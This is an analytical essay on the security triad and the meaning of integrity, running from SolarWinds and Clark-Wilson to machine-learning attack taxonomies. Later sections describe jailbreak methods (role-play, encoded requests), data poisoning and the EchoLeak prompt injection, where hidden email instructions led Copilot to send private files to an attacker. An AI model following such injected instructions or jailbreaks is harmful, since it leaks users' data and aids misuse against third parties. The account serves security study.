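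The SolarWinds compromise of 2020 defeated another common check, the digital signature on a software update. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that built Orion from its source code. When a build began, their malware swapped one source file for an altered version and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result and shipped it as a routine update. Customers who checked the signature found it valid, because it proved only that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since the signing.

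Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The attackers used it to spy more deeply on about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to ask their software suppliers for better evidence of what was in their products and how they had built them.

In both cases the attackers corrupted something that other people trusted in order to learn secrets, so they attacked integrity but the damage was to confidentiality. Engineers and governments responded by working hard on narrow integrity throughout this period, as Clark and Wilson had urged businesses to do in 1987.

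### What incident counts can show

Verizon's latest report covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. It records which of the three properties each of 31,850 incidents affected.

| Property | Share of incidents | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 82% | Someone without permission views or downloads data |
| Integrity | 64% | Someone installs unauthorized software, or a phishing message manipulates a person into clicking a link |
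| Availability | 53% | A flood of traffic succeeds, or ransomware makes data unusable |

The shares add up to 199 per cent, so the average incident affected about two properties. This makes it difficult to name a single leading property. Ransomware was involved in 48 per cent of the breaches.

Confidentiality comes first in this count, but the result depends partly on how Verizon counts. Verizon reserves the word "breach" for incidents with confirmed disclosure, so every breach includes a loss of confidentiality. The 64 per cent for integrity includes people who clicked on a bad link, and would be smaller without them, though most definitions of integrity concern data and programs. The share of availability incidents recorded as interruptions rose partly because Verizon began to record the downtime that ransomware causes as well as the encryption. Small changes in recording practice can change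 the numbers a lot. Verizon classed 82 per cent of incidents involving lost or stolen equipment as breaches in the previous year's report but only 17 per cent in this year's, perhaps because owners could not tell whether anyone had looked at the data.

The 2025 *Threat Landscape* from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, shows almost the opposite. Of the 4,875 incidents it covers from July 2024 to June 2025, 77 per cent were denial-of-service attacks, compared with about 17 per cent in Verizon's data. Most of the attacks in ENISA's count came from hacktivists, who attack websites to make a political point, and only about 2 per cent of hacktivist incidents interrupted a service. Availability's lead in ENISA's count is therefore much less clear if only successful attacks are included.

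The two organizations also learn about incidents in different ways. Many of Verizon's contributors are investigators, insurers and police forces, who usually hear about an attack because it has done damage. In an appendix to the report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue writes that an incident enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor could report it. He warns readers not to mistake ransomware's 48 per cent share of breaches for a 48 per cent chance of suffering it. Verizon puts the random error for incidents at no more than 0.7 percentage points, but that figure does not include these selection effects. Verizon acknowledges that very common crimes such as ransomware may be overrepresented.

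Silent tampering is probably the most undercounted failure. Staff notice at once when a hospital's database is down, and thieves often advertise stolen records, but a changed dose may look like any other number. A short outage and a fatal error also count equally, as one incident each. The counts cannot show whether the web moved from one era to the next, because Verizon published its first report in 2008, after the supposed change.

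Overall, the second era fits the claim better than the first. Breach laws and the spread of HTTPS show a sustained effort to protect personal data, and most of the serious incidents in Verizon's data involved disclosure. But confidentiality was never far ahead. Ransomware made availability a daily worry for hospitals and shops, while the GDPR and HTTPS protected integrity too. More accurately, confidentiality joined availability as a standard requirement for ordinary websites.

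### When sites took themselves offline

In October 2026 many organizations changed their priorities within a day. On the evening of 20 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites, warned of two critical flaws and said a fix would follow the next afternoon. Krebs (2026) explained in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that an attacker could use the flaws to take full control of a server. The attacker could then read the data, change it or shut the site down.

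For some hours, owners knew their sites were vulnerable but could not repair them. The EU's computer emergency team advised owners who would not be able to apply the fix immediately to consider going offline, according to KSL's *Cyber agency warns websites may go dark as PHP prepares critical fix*. Several governments did so without waiting for the fix. Finland suspended public online services and the Dutch cybersecurity agency shut down its own website, according to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026). Nintendo also took services down, according to Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, kept some supporting services offline until it could update them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through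 AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

These owners temporarily gave up availability to protect confidentiality and integrity. But closing a site can also make sense for someone who cares only about availability. For example, if closing a council's website takes it offline for 12 hours, and rebuilding it after an intrusion would take 240 hours (ten days), then staying open has an expected downtime of 240 × *p* hours, where *p* is the chance of an intrusion during the wait. Closing means less expected downtime if *p* is more than 5 per cent. By 26 October SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation, but the owners could not have known that when they decided.

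The maintainers had faced a similar choice earlier. On 11 August, ten weeks before the fix appeared, the security firm Calif had told them that an attacker could take over servers. Keeping the flaw secret protected sites while a small group worked on the repair, but it also left site owners unaware of the danger. The flaw did not stay completely secret. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit it on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, according to EconoTimes. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, later called the delay a "structural failure".

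A short shutdown was not enough for some website owners. A researcher at the security firm Detectify told Greig that roughly half of all PHP websites run versions too old to receive the official fix. Their owners had to upgrade, find a fix from another supplier or stay exposed. Other owners could not shut down at all. A council can usually do without its website for an afternoon, but a hospital that needs its records during surgery would do better to disconnect the server from the internet and keep it running for the doctors inside the building.

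## Two meanings of integrity: unaltered data and correct data

Verizon counts a click on a phishing link as a loss of integrity. Schneier and Ottenheimer's list of integrity failures includes a rocket that destroyed itself because of a programming error. Whether integrity led in any era therefore depends on which failures count as integrity failures.

In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier gives integrity a narrow and a broad meaning. Narrow integrity means that nobody tampers with data in storage or in transit. Someone who edits a bank balance or deletes an entry from a criminal record violates it. Broad integrity means that data is correct from collection to deletion, so an honest mistake, such as a nurse typing 50 milligrams instead of 5, violates only the broad meaning.

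The undo button, one of Schneier's examples of a simple integrity measure, makes sense only under the broad meaning. A writer who accidentally deletes her own paragraph is authorized to delete it, so undo does not reverse an unauthorized change. Schneier also thinks that a system can breach integrity before any data is wrong. He argues that a system that cannot guarantee the accuracy of its data has an integrity problem even if nobody has manipulated the data, just as a website that leaves personal data exposed has a privacy problem even if nobody looks at it.

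A common technical definition, from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), falls between the two. It defines data integrity as the property that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost "in an unauthorized ...". This includes damage caused by a failing disk as well as by an intruder. It does not include whether the data is true, which Shirey calls "correctness integrity", or whether its source deserves trust, which he calls "source integrity". If a faulty thermometer reports 37°C for every patient and the hospital's computer stores those readings unchanged, they have data integrity in Shirey's sense, but a patient with a fever will appear healthy.

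### Clark and Wilson's model of business records

The broad meaning is older than the current concern about AI. In April 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, presented *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that computer security had concentrated on military secrecy and neglected what businesses needed. *Commercial Security*, a text on the University of Cambridge's website, explains their argument that a business usually cares more that its records accurately show its stock and money than that they all stay secret. An Ernst & Whinney survey from the period found that computer users ranked availability high, integrity medium and confidentiality low.

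Clark and Wilson's model combines well-formed transactions, separation of duties and checks of data against the outside world. Accountants used all three long before computers, and double-entry bookkeeping shows how they work together.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy buys 200 vials of a blood thinner on credit for £1,000. The bookkeeper records the amount twice, as a debit to the account for drug stocks and as a credit to the account for money owed to suppliers. Let *D* be the total of all debits in the books and *C* the total of all credits. The books balance if *D* − *C* = 0. If they balanced before the purchase, they still do, because (*D* + 1,000) − (*C* + 1,000) = *D* − *C* = 0. If the bookkeeper had recorded the amount in only one account, the books would no longer balance.

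A well-formed transaction is a change that keeps the data valid. In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change the data only by running approved programs that make well-formed transactions, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Another program first checks that the data is valid, for example that the books balance. If the data starts out valid and every approved program keeps it valid, it will still be valid after any number of transactions.

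But balanced books can be false. A dishonest pharmacist could invent a delivery, enter £1,000 on both sides and share the payment with a friend who poses as the supplier. Separation of duties makes this harder because one person orders the drugs, a second counts the boxes that arrive, and a third pays the supplier after comparing the order, the delivery record and the invoice. The pharmacist would then need an accomplice inside the hospital. *Commercial Security* explains that the person who enters new stock also should not check stock out, since that person could adjust both entries to hide a theft.

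The last step is to compare the records with the world. If the records list 200 vials and the shelf holds 150, somebody has to count the vials to find the error, because no calculation inside the computer could reveal it. Clark and Wilson later wrote that data with integrity is consistent with itself and also has "a good correspondence to real world expectations". They concluded that integrity controls can never be entirely inside the computer.

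The Clark-Wilson model works best where people can say exactly what a valid record looks like. It suits a ledger, which must balance, better than a doctor's letter, which has no similar rule. Robert Jueneman, a security specialist at Computer Sciences Corporation, pointed out that Clark and Wilson seemed to have traditional business programs in mind, such as payroll and stock control, and had not dealt with patient monitoring, air traffic control or even word processing.

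### Why specialists could not agree on a definition

Clark and Wilson's paper prompted two workshops. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989) describes the second, which brought 66 people to NIST in January 1989. By then most specialists thought that military-style access rules, including Biba's reversal of them, did not suit business data. The participants agreed on useful controls, such as separation of duties and audit trails, but not on how to define integrity.

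Robert Courtney, who co-chaired the workshop, had circulated a definition under which data, software, equipment or even people had integrity if they met an expectation of quality that was set in advance and adequate for the purpose. A group working on operating systems called this "overly broad" because it could apply equally well to confidentiality and availability. For example, a system that leaks secrets also fails to meet an expectation of quality.

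Participants also disagreed about whether integrity comes in degrees. Courtney held that data either met the expectation or did not, while others thought data could have more or less integrity. One group argued so long about the definition that it settled on a formula in which *X* has property *P* if it satisfies specification *Y* with probability *Z*, without saying what *P* was. The group made more progress when it considered a patient's medical record. It agreed that good data should be accurate, timely, consistent, complete and hard to corrupt, and that people should know where it came from.

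These are reasonable qualities to want in a medical record, but they have little to do with whether an intruder changed it. Ruthberg and Polk doubted that a single definition of integrity would be enough, and advised writers to state which one they were using.

### Schneier and Ottenheimer's four kinds

The *Spectrum* essay divides integrity into four kinds.

| Kind | What it requires | The authors' example of a failure | Some of their remedies |
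|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Data entering a system is authentic and of good quality | A mistaken command at Facebook in 2021 | Signed sensor readings, several sources to compare |
| Processing | The system turns inputs into outputs correctly | A control-room program that did not refresh properly before the North American blackout of 2003 | Mathematical proofs about algorithms, monitoring |
| Storage | Data stays correct while a system stores or sends it | A corrupted file that halted US flights in 2023 | Backups, cryptographic checks for changes |
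| Contextual | Information flows in line with the norms of its setting | A smart speaker that uses family conversations to build advertising profiles | Limits on what data may be used for |

Separating input, processing and storage failures can help an engineer look for the source of an error. But the category can depend on where one system ends and another begins. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds while NASA's expected newton-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so NASA underestimated the thrusters' effect by that factor. The essay calls this a processing failure, but the numbers were correct in Lockheed Martin's units and reached NASA unchanged, so from NASA's side it was also an input failure.

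The term "contextual integrity" comes from a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The *Spectrum* essay uses the term without naming her. In her theory, sharing information can be compatible with privacy, depending on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient drinks heavily may tell the liver specialist treating her. Telling the patient's employer would violate contextual integrity, even though the information is true.

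"Integrity" in Nissenbaum's phrase describes the setting and its norms, not the accuracy of the data. The doctor's disclosure would be no better if the record were accurate, and it might be worse. Schneier and Ottenheimer use the term more loosely than Nissenbaum does. They list as a contextual failure that the image generator Midjourney often drew chief executives as white men regardless of what users had asked for. This is a good example of bias, but it didn't involve anyone's information reaching the wrong person.

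### Four failures under each definition

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a file of new detection rules that called for 21 input values, but the program on their computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Schneier also gives restarting a computer as an example of a simple integrity measure, but here it usually did not help, because the program loaded the same file again. Customers had given CrowdStrike permission to send updates, and the file arrived exactly as CrowdStrike had written it.

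On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a Facebook engineer issued a command meant to measure spare capacity on the network between the company's data centres, but it disconnected them. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook declined to tell Communications of the ACM more about the tool. The servers that help browsers find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew their own addresses from the internet, as designed. The servers were still running, but nobody outside could find them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours. Schneier and Ottenheimer blame the input, but one could equally blame the processing in the audit tool.

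The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps a database of notices that warn pilots about hazards such as closed runways. In January 2023, contractors synchronizing the main database with its backup deleted files by mistake. On the morning of 11 January, the FAA halted domestic departures while it checked whether its safety information was sound. The agency chose to lose some availability rather than let pilots rely on notices it could not trust.

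On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. ChatGPT's servers fetched data over shared connections, which returned answers in the order of the requests. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, its answer stayed on the connection and could go to the next user. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Schneier and Ottenheimer call this a failure of storage integrity and note that users could not prove the conversations weren't theirs.

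| Case | Did someone without permission change data? | Did anyone change or lose data by accident? | Was anything incorrect? | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | No | No | Yes, the update | Loss of availability |
| Facebook | No | Arguably, the network's settings | Yes, the command and the audit tool | Loss of availability |
| Flight halt | No | Yes, the deleted files | Yes, the database | Loss of availability |
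| ChatGPT | No | No | Yes, the matching of answers to users | Loss of confidentiality |

None of the four failures violated integrity in the narrow sense, and the flight halt is the only one that Shirey's definition clearly covers. All four violated integrity in the broad sense, but so does almost any malfunction, because a malfunctioning machine has done something incorrectly.

Schneier and Ottenheimer have a point that the harm alone does not explain what went wrong. Better testing would have saved CrowdStrike's customers, but more servers would not have, because each new server would have received the same update. But the harm matters too. An engineer who recorded the ChatGPT leak only as a loss of integrity might fix the bug and forget to tell users that strangers had seen their data. A report that gives both the cause and the harm would be more useful than one that picks a single property.

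### Faithful falsehoods and hallucinated answers

Data can be false even though nobody has altered it. Suppose a patient who drinks alcohol tells a nurse that he doesn't. The nurse types his answer correctly and the database stores it unchanged, so the record has narrow integrity. Whether it has broad integrity depends on how the record is meant to be read. It is false as a description of the patient's drinking, but true as a record of what he told the nurse. A hospital can avoid some errors by also recording who made each statement.

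Sometimes a system should preserve a false statement. If a witness lies in court, an accurate transcript must contain the lie. "Correct" data can therefore mean data that matches its source or data that matches the facts, and a system designer may have to choose between them.

A language model can also hallucinate, giving a fluent but false answer, such as a reference to a court case that never happened. This can happen even when nobody has changed the question, the model weights or the answer, so the answer can be false and still have integrity in the narrow sense. The *Communications* essay, *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, describes "subtly flawed outputs that appear valid on the surface", although it is mainly about systems that cannot cope with corrupted or manipulated data.

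A hallucination is a clear failure of broad integrity if the system's job is to give true answers. It is less clear that the processing failed, because the software may have calculated the probability of each token exactly as its designers intended and then chosen a likely one. Clark and Wilson's method depends on someone certifying that a program does what it should. This is possible for a program that posts invoices because the rules of bookkeeping determine the correct result. Nobody has a comparable rule that a computer could use to determine whether an arbitrary English sentence is true. Checking the answer usually means looking outside the model, as the stocktaker does by counting vials.

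### Quality, truth and authenticity

Critics of the broad meaning object that it covers problems that already have names. A wrong dose is a problem of data quality, a faulty aircraft sensor is a problem of safety, and a lie is a problem of truth. Schneier and Ottenheimer's list includes all three kinds. Its aircraft example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control system pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Aviation engineers have their own methods for such failures, and it is not obvious that security specialists would do better.

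Clive Robinson, a frequent commenter on Schneier's blog, argued that "integrity" was the wrong word. He took it to mean that data travels from one place to another without meaningful change, so garbage that arrives unchanged still has integrity. He thought the real problem with the data going into AI systems was whether it was true. Another commenter, signing as lurker, replied that the integrity of a whole system must include the step at which a sensor turns the physical world into data. That seems right for a car, since an unaltered but false reading doesn't help its passengers, but it gives the word a broader meaning than it used to have.

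The disagreement extends to the adjective. English has no everyday word for a system with integrity. Schneier wants to revive "integrous", which the *Oxford English Dictionary* marks as obsolete and illustrates with a sentence from 1657. Gary Stoneburner, another reader, suggested "correct". According to SC Media, Schneier said at the RSA Conference in March 2026 that integrity "is about being correct". If so, "correct" would be the clearer word. "Integrous" would be more useful if it had a narrower meaning, for instance that a system can show where its data came from and who has changed it.

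Donn Parker, a security researcher at SRI International, objected to the triad itself. Parker (1995), in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, argued that it needed three more properties:

- **Utility** means that information is useful. A company that encrypts its only copy of a file and loses the key still has the file but cannot use it.
- **Authenticity** means that information is genuine and conforms to reality.
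- **Possession** means control of information. Burglars who steal all of a company's tapes and hold them for ransom have taken possession of the data even if they never read it.

Parker thought other specialists had stretched integrity to include authenticity. He defined integrity as information being whole, sound and complete. He described a book distributor who replaced an obscure publisher's name with a famous one and sold the book abroad. The book had integrity because its text was complete, but it lacked authenticity because the publisher's name was false. In another case, a software company delivered an accounts program without its check for duplicate payments, and an accountant at the client company used the gap to embezzle money. Parker called this a loss of integrity because part of the program was missing. If the check had been present but faulty, he would have called it a loss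 of authenticity. Most engineers would probably see the same problem in both versions, because both let people steal.

Parker wanted each loss to fall under exactly one property, but his remedies overlap. He listed double-entry bookkeeping first as a control for authenticity and later as a control for both authenticity and integrity. He wrote that integrity concerns the internal structure of information and authenticity concerns its agreement with external facts. Clark and Wilson made a similar distinction between internal consistency and correspondence with the real world, but they called both integrity.

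Authenticity is still worth keeping separate from narrow integrity, because a forged letter can reach its reader unaltered. Shirey explains that authenticity does depend on integrity, since nobody can confirm who sent a message if someone has changed it on the way. In a discussion started by Caute_cautim on the forum of ISC2, an association of security professionals, one participant dismissed authenticity as "just Integrity with a fine tuning aspect turned on". Help Net Security's *A humble proposal* would instead add authenticity to the triad, along with non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone did something.

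### Whether a security failure needs an attacker

Schneier answers the objection that the broad meaning covers too much by arguing that accidents can be security failures. In his 2026 talk, he asked whether the CrowdStrike outage was a cyber incident, given that nobody acted maliciously. He thought that failures causing widespread harm were "indeed security failures".

Confidentiality and availability support his view, because a misdirected email or an overheated server counts as a failure even without an attacker, and it would be odd to require one only for integrity. Accidents also show what an attacker could do. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of computers through a channel their owners trusted, and the SolarWinds attackers spread their code through a similar channel.

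The size of the harm is a poor test, however. The collapse of a badly built bridge causes widespread harm, but few people would call it a security failure. The test also fits poorly with Schneier's comparison between integrity and privacy, in which a system can be in breach before anyone is harmed. A better reason to include CrowdStrike is that its software had deep access to other people's computers, and security engineers are responsible for deciding which software gets such access and how to limit the damage if it fails.

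Defences that work against accidents may not work against attackers. Suppose a computer attaches a 32-bit check code to a patient's record. If random damage scrambles the record, the chance that it still matches the code is about 1 in 4.3 billion. But if the method for computing the code is public and uses no secret, an attacker can change the dose in the record, compute a new code and pass the check every time. A digital signature would stop this attacker, but it would not detect the error if a nurse entered the wrong dose and signed the record.

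### What each meaning predicts

Integrity in the narrow sense of unaltered data supports fairly precise predictions. If it fails, somebody changed data without permission, so investigators should look for a stolen password, a flaw in the access rules or a corrupt insider. Computers can often detect such changes by comparing a file's hash with one recorded earlier. Signatures and tighter permissions should reduce failures. If they do not, either the controls are weak or the failures have another cause.

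The cause of a failure of broad integrity is much harder to identify, because a broken sensor, a tired nurse and an intruder can all produce the same wrong number. Cryptography alone will not be enough to ensure that data is correct. As the *Spectrum* essay puts it, "Encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors." Someone will need to check the data with a second sensor, a second person or a visit to the storeroom.

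The choice of meaning also affects the forecast that integrity will be the main security problem for AI agents and connected devices. Under the narrow meaning, the forecast could be wrong, for example if data theft causes more harm than tampering. Under the broad meaning, it is almost bound to come true, since most accidents involving agents or devices will include an error somewhere, even if the damage is an outage or a leak. Testing the forecast would require deciding in advance which errors count.

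Neither meaning quite fits Schneier's best-known examples. When someone puts stickers on a road sign to mislead a self-driving car, the camera records the sign as it looks. In a prompt injection, the attacker may send an ordinary email that nobody alters on the way. In both cases an outsider controls what the system does without changing any of its stored data, so a strict reading of narrow integrity would not cover these attacks. Broad integrity includes them, but it also includes accidental errors, such as a car misreading a sign covered in snow. It therefore doesn't separate accidents from attackers, who can look for a new way to fool the camera after engineers fix the first one.

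## How the three properties are applied to machine-learning systems

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning use a meaning of integrity that falls between the narrow and the broad one. They count a failure as a violation of integrity only if someone causes it on purpose, but the attacker can do this by fooling the model, without altering any stored data. A sticker put on a road sign to mislead a self-driving car therefore violates integrity, while snow that misleads it does not.

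### An early classification for spam filters and intrusion detectors

This usage goes back at least to 2006, when *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues) sorted attacks on learning systems partly by the property they violate. Its main example was an intrusion detector, which labels each event on a network as normal or as an intrusion. In an integrity attack, the detector labels an intrusion as normal. In an availability attack, it makes so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that it becomes effectively unusable.

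Suppose a hospital's email filter handles 1,000 messages a day, of which 100 are spam. In an integrity attack, an attacker might get one fraudulent invoice past the filter while it sorts the other 999 messages correctly. The filter would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would have failed on the message that mattered. In an availability attack, the attacker might instead cause the filter to block 400 of the 900 legitimate messages, reducing its accuracy to 60 per cent. This may serve the same purpose, because the staff will probably switch the filter off, letting all the spam through. Barreno and colleagues similarly warned that an attacker might degrade a detector to force administrators to disable it.

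Barreno and colleagues also asked whether the attacker influences the training or only probes the finished system, and whether the attacker has a particular target or will accept any success. Each question has two answers, so combining them with the two properties, integrity and availability, gives eight kinds of attack, none of them against confidentiality. Barreno and colleagues treated secrecy as a defence, and they considered attackers who learn how a detector makes its decisions mainly as a step towards getting an intrusion past it.

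Ten years later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues applied all three properties to machine learning in *SoK* (2016). Confidentiality covered both the model, which may be valuable intellectual property, and its training data, such as patients' records. They defined an integrity attack as one that makes a model behave as the attacker chooses, and an availability attack as an integrity attack that prevents people from getting meaningful outputs.

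### NIST's definitions

NIST publishes a more detailed classification, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They treat predictive and generative AI separately. Predictive AI assigns a label or estimates a number, for example by judging whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on both by what the attacker wants to achieve:

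- **Availability breakdown.** The attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
- **Integrity violation.** The attacker forces the system to perform badly at its intended task and to produce what the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise.** The attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information, such as training data or model weights.

Researchers in machine-learning security usually write "privacy" where other security specialists would write "confidentiality". This can mislead readers, because a company whose rival reconstructs its model has suffered a privacy compromise in this sense even if the model contains nothing about any person.

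All three definitions require a deliberate attack, so the classification excludes errors such as an X-ray model missing a tumour because its designers trained it badly, or a chatbot inventing a court case. It also excludes conventional attacks on the computers that run AI. For example, it would not include a thief copying model weights with a stolen password, although the company would lose the same secret as in an attack that the classification covers.

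### When wrong answers count as a loss of availability

The NIST definition of availability resembles the traditional one, but under it a system can lose availability while still running normally. For example, if an attacker adds enough bad examples to the training data, a hospital's X-ray model may become wrong so often that doctors stop using it, even though the server still answers every request within a second. A traditional engineer would report that the system was available and that its data had lost integrity. Vassilev and colleagues call this "availability poisoning" because the model is no longer useful.

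They distinguish it from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers in a few chosen cases and which they class as an integrity violation. The two differ in scale, with no exact threshold between them. If the model reads 1,000 X-rays, an attacker who makes it miss one patient's tumour has violated integrity, and one who makes it misread 400 has violated availability.

Some attacks are therefore hard to classify. Vassilev and colleagues list clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels, under both integrity and availability. They also discuss an attack on detectors that protect industrial plants and learn from the plant's own readings. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during training can teach such a detector to miss real attacks later. Vassilev and colleagues describe this under availability poisoning, but Barreno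 and colleagues would have called a missed attack a failure of integrity.

The distinction still helps defenders. A hospital that regularly tests its model on 1,000 X-rays with known diagnoses would notice if its accuracy fell from 95 to 60 per cent. The same test would probably miss an attack that affected only one patient. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary performance measures usually reveal availability poisoning, but that targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

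### Misuse as a fourth category

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker objective, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. The best-known method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or write the request in a code that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. Cisco, which employs two of the report's authors, wrote on its blog that the edition before the 2025 one also included misuse.

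Misuse fits the triad badly because the victim is often someone outside the system. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, the person in danger is the one the user intends to poison. The model may reveal no private data, its explanation may be accurate, its weights are unchanged, and other users can still reach it.

One could also call a jailbreak an integrity violation, because the developer intended the model to refuse and the attacker made it do something else. This is close to the NIST definition of an integrity violation. A separate category for misuse is most useful for showing who needs protection. In most other attacks, an outsider harms the system's owner or users, but in misuse the attacker is usually a user, so measures that protect users from outsiders may not help.

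### Counting the classes of attack

The index to the NIST report lists classes of attack under the property they violate, so it can be used to roughly test Schneier's statement that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks. Some classes appear under several headings, so the last column counts each class once per property.

| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI | Total entries | Distinct classes |
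|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Integrity | 7 | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Misuse | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The index also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, with one class for each type of AI. It describes how an attack arrives rather than which property it violates.)

By this count, Schneier's statement is wrong. Integrity leads for predictive AI and privacy leads for generative AI. Overall, the two tie with 13 entries each, and neither has a majority. If each class is counted only once, privacy leads by 12 to 11.

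Counting by method gives a different result. Of the 33 entries under availability, integrity and privacy, about 25, or three quarters, involve corrupting the training data, the model or the material that the model reads. These include six of the nine privacy entries for generative AI, such as hidden instructions that make a model leak a user's files. Some of the 25 are debatable, since a user who types a malicious prompt has arguably not corrupted anything, but excluding those direct prompts still leaves 22, or two thirds. Schneier is therefore right about how most classes of attack work, but not about what they damage.

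Neither count measures how often attacks happen. Eight of the eleven availability and integrity entries for predictive AI are forms of poisoning, but Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training. They describe only a few real cases, such as Twitter users corrupting Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 and attackers sending millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Misuse has a single entry, although anyone with a chatbot account can attempt a jailbreak.

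The number of classes also depends on how finely NIST divides them. It separates evasion attacks by someone who cannot see inside a predictive model from other evasion attacks, but groups role-play, secret codes and rare languages together under prompt injection. NIST added the index to make attacks easier to define and look up, so its entries need not be equally important.

The index is also slightly unreliable. It omits two availability attacks on generative AI that have codes in the body of the report, and adding them would raise the availability total from seven to nine. On the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST has also acknowledged an error on the page of the report that contains all the predictive classes. A difference of one or two entries therefore means very little.

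### EchoLeak: a corrupted instruction and a leaked secret

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the method and the damage need separate labels. Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with genuine documents. The model would then follow the attacker's instructions, and private data would go to a server the attacker controlled. The employee did not have to click anything.

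An earlier attack on the same product required the user to click a link. *Trust No AI*, a 2024 paper that sorts prompt injections by the three properties, describes how a malicious email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in the link. A researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

EchoLeak's public record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), names the damage in its title and lists the method, "injection", as the type of weakness. The severity scores combine how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do, with a separate rating for the damage to each of the three properties. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, rating its effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure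 Vulnerability* (2025). The US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5 and rated the effect on integrity as none, according to Intruder's *CVE 2025 32711*.

Based on both scores, EchoLeak would be classed as a confidentiality failure. Schneier counts prompt injection as an integrity attack, so he would class it as an integrity failure. Vassilev and colleagues allow for both views by describing some attacks of this kind as a blend of integrity and privacy attacks.

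Treating EchoLeak as an integrity failure suggests stopping strangers' emails from directing the model, while treating it as a confidentiality failure suggests stopping private data from being sent to unknown servers. Either fix could have blocked the attack, and a careful company would want both in case one failed. Encrypting the files would not have been enough, because Copilot had permission to read them.

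EchoLeak also illustrates the difference between classes and incidents. Microsoft fixed it before the public announcement in June 2025, and nobody had found evidence that criminals had used it, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). A count of known breaches would therefore exclude it, even though it showed that the attack worked against a widely used product.

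Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, deal with the problem by placing risks in a chain. Their survey of 128 papers identifies seven risks for agents. Three are consequences that match the triad: leaked data, unauthorized actions or corrupted data, and exhausted resources. The other four come earlier in the chain and can lead to any of the three:

- The agent takes in material from untrusted sources.
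- It follows the wrong instructions.
- It lets data flow where it should not.
- It makes mistakes, including hallucinations.

This describes EchoLeak better than any single property does, because it covers both where the attack entered and what harm it did. It also shows how attackers can exploit an unintended error. Models that write software sometimes recommend code packages that do not exist. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register the invented names that models produce most often and publish malicious code under them. The NIST classification would exclude the hallucination because it is accidental, even though attackers can use it to deliver malicious code.

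### Proposals to add a fourth property for agents

In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) add accountability to the three properties for AI agents, meaning the ability to identify who is responsible for an agent's decisions and their results. They argue that this matters more when an agent acts without direct human oversight. Responsibility may also differ depending on whether an employee brings a personal agent to work or a company builds one into its own software.

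Accountability is separate from confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose a hospital's agent orders £10,000 of the correct drug from the correct supplier. No secret has leaked, every record is accurate and the system is running, but nobody can tell whether a pharmacist approved the purchase. An auditor would find fault with this even though all three properties hold.

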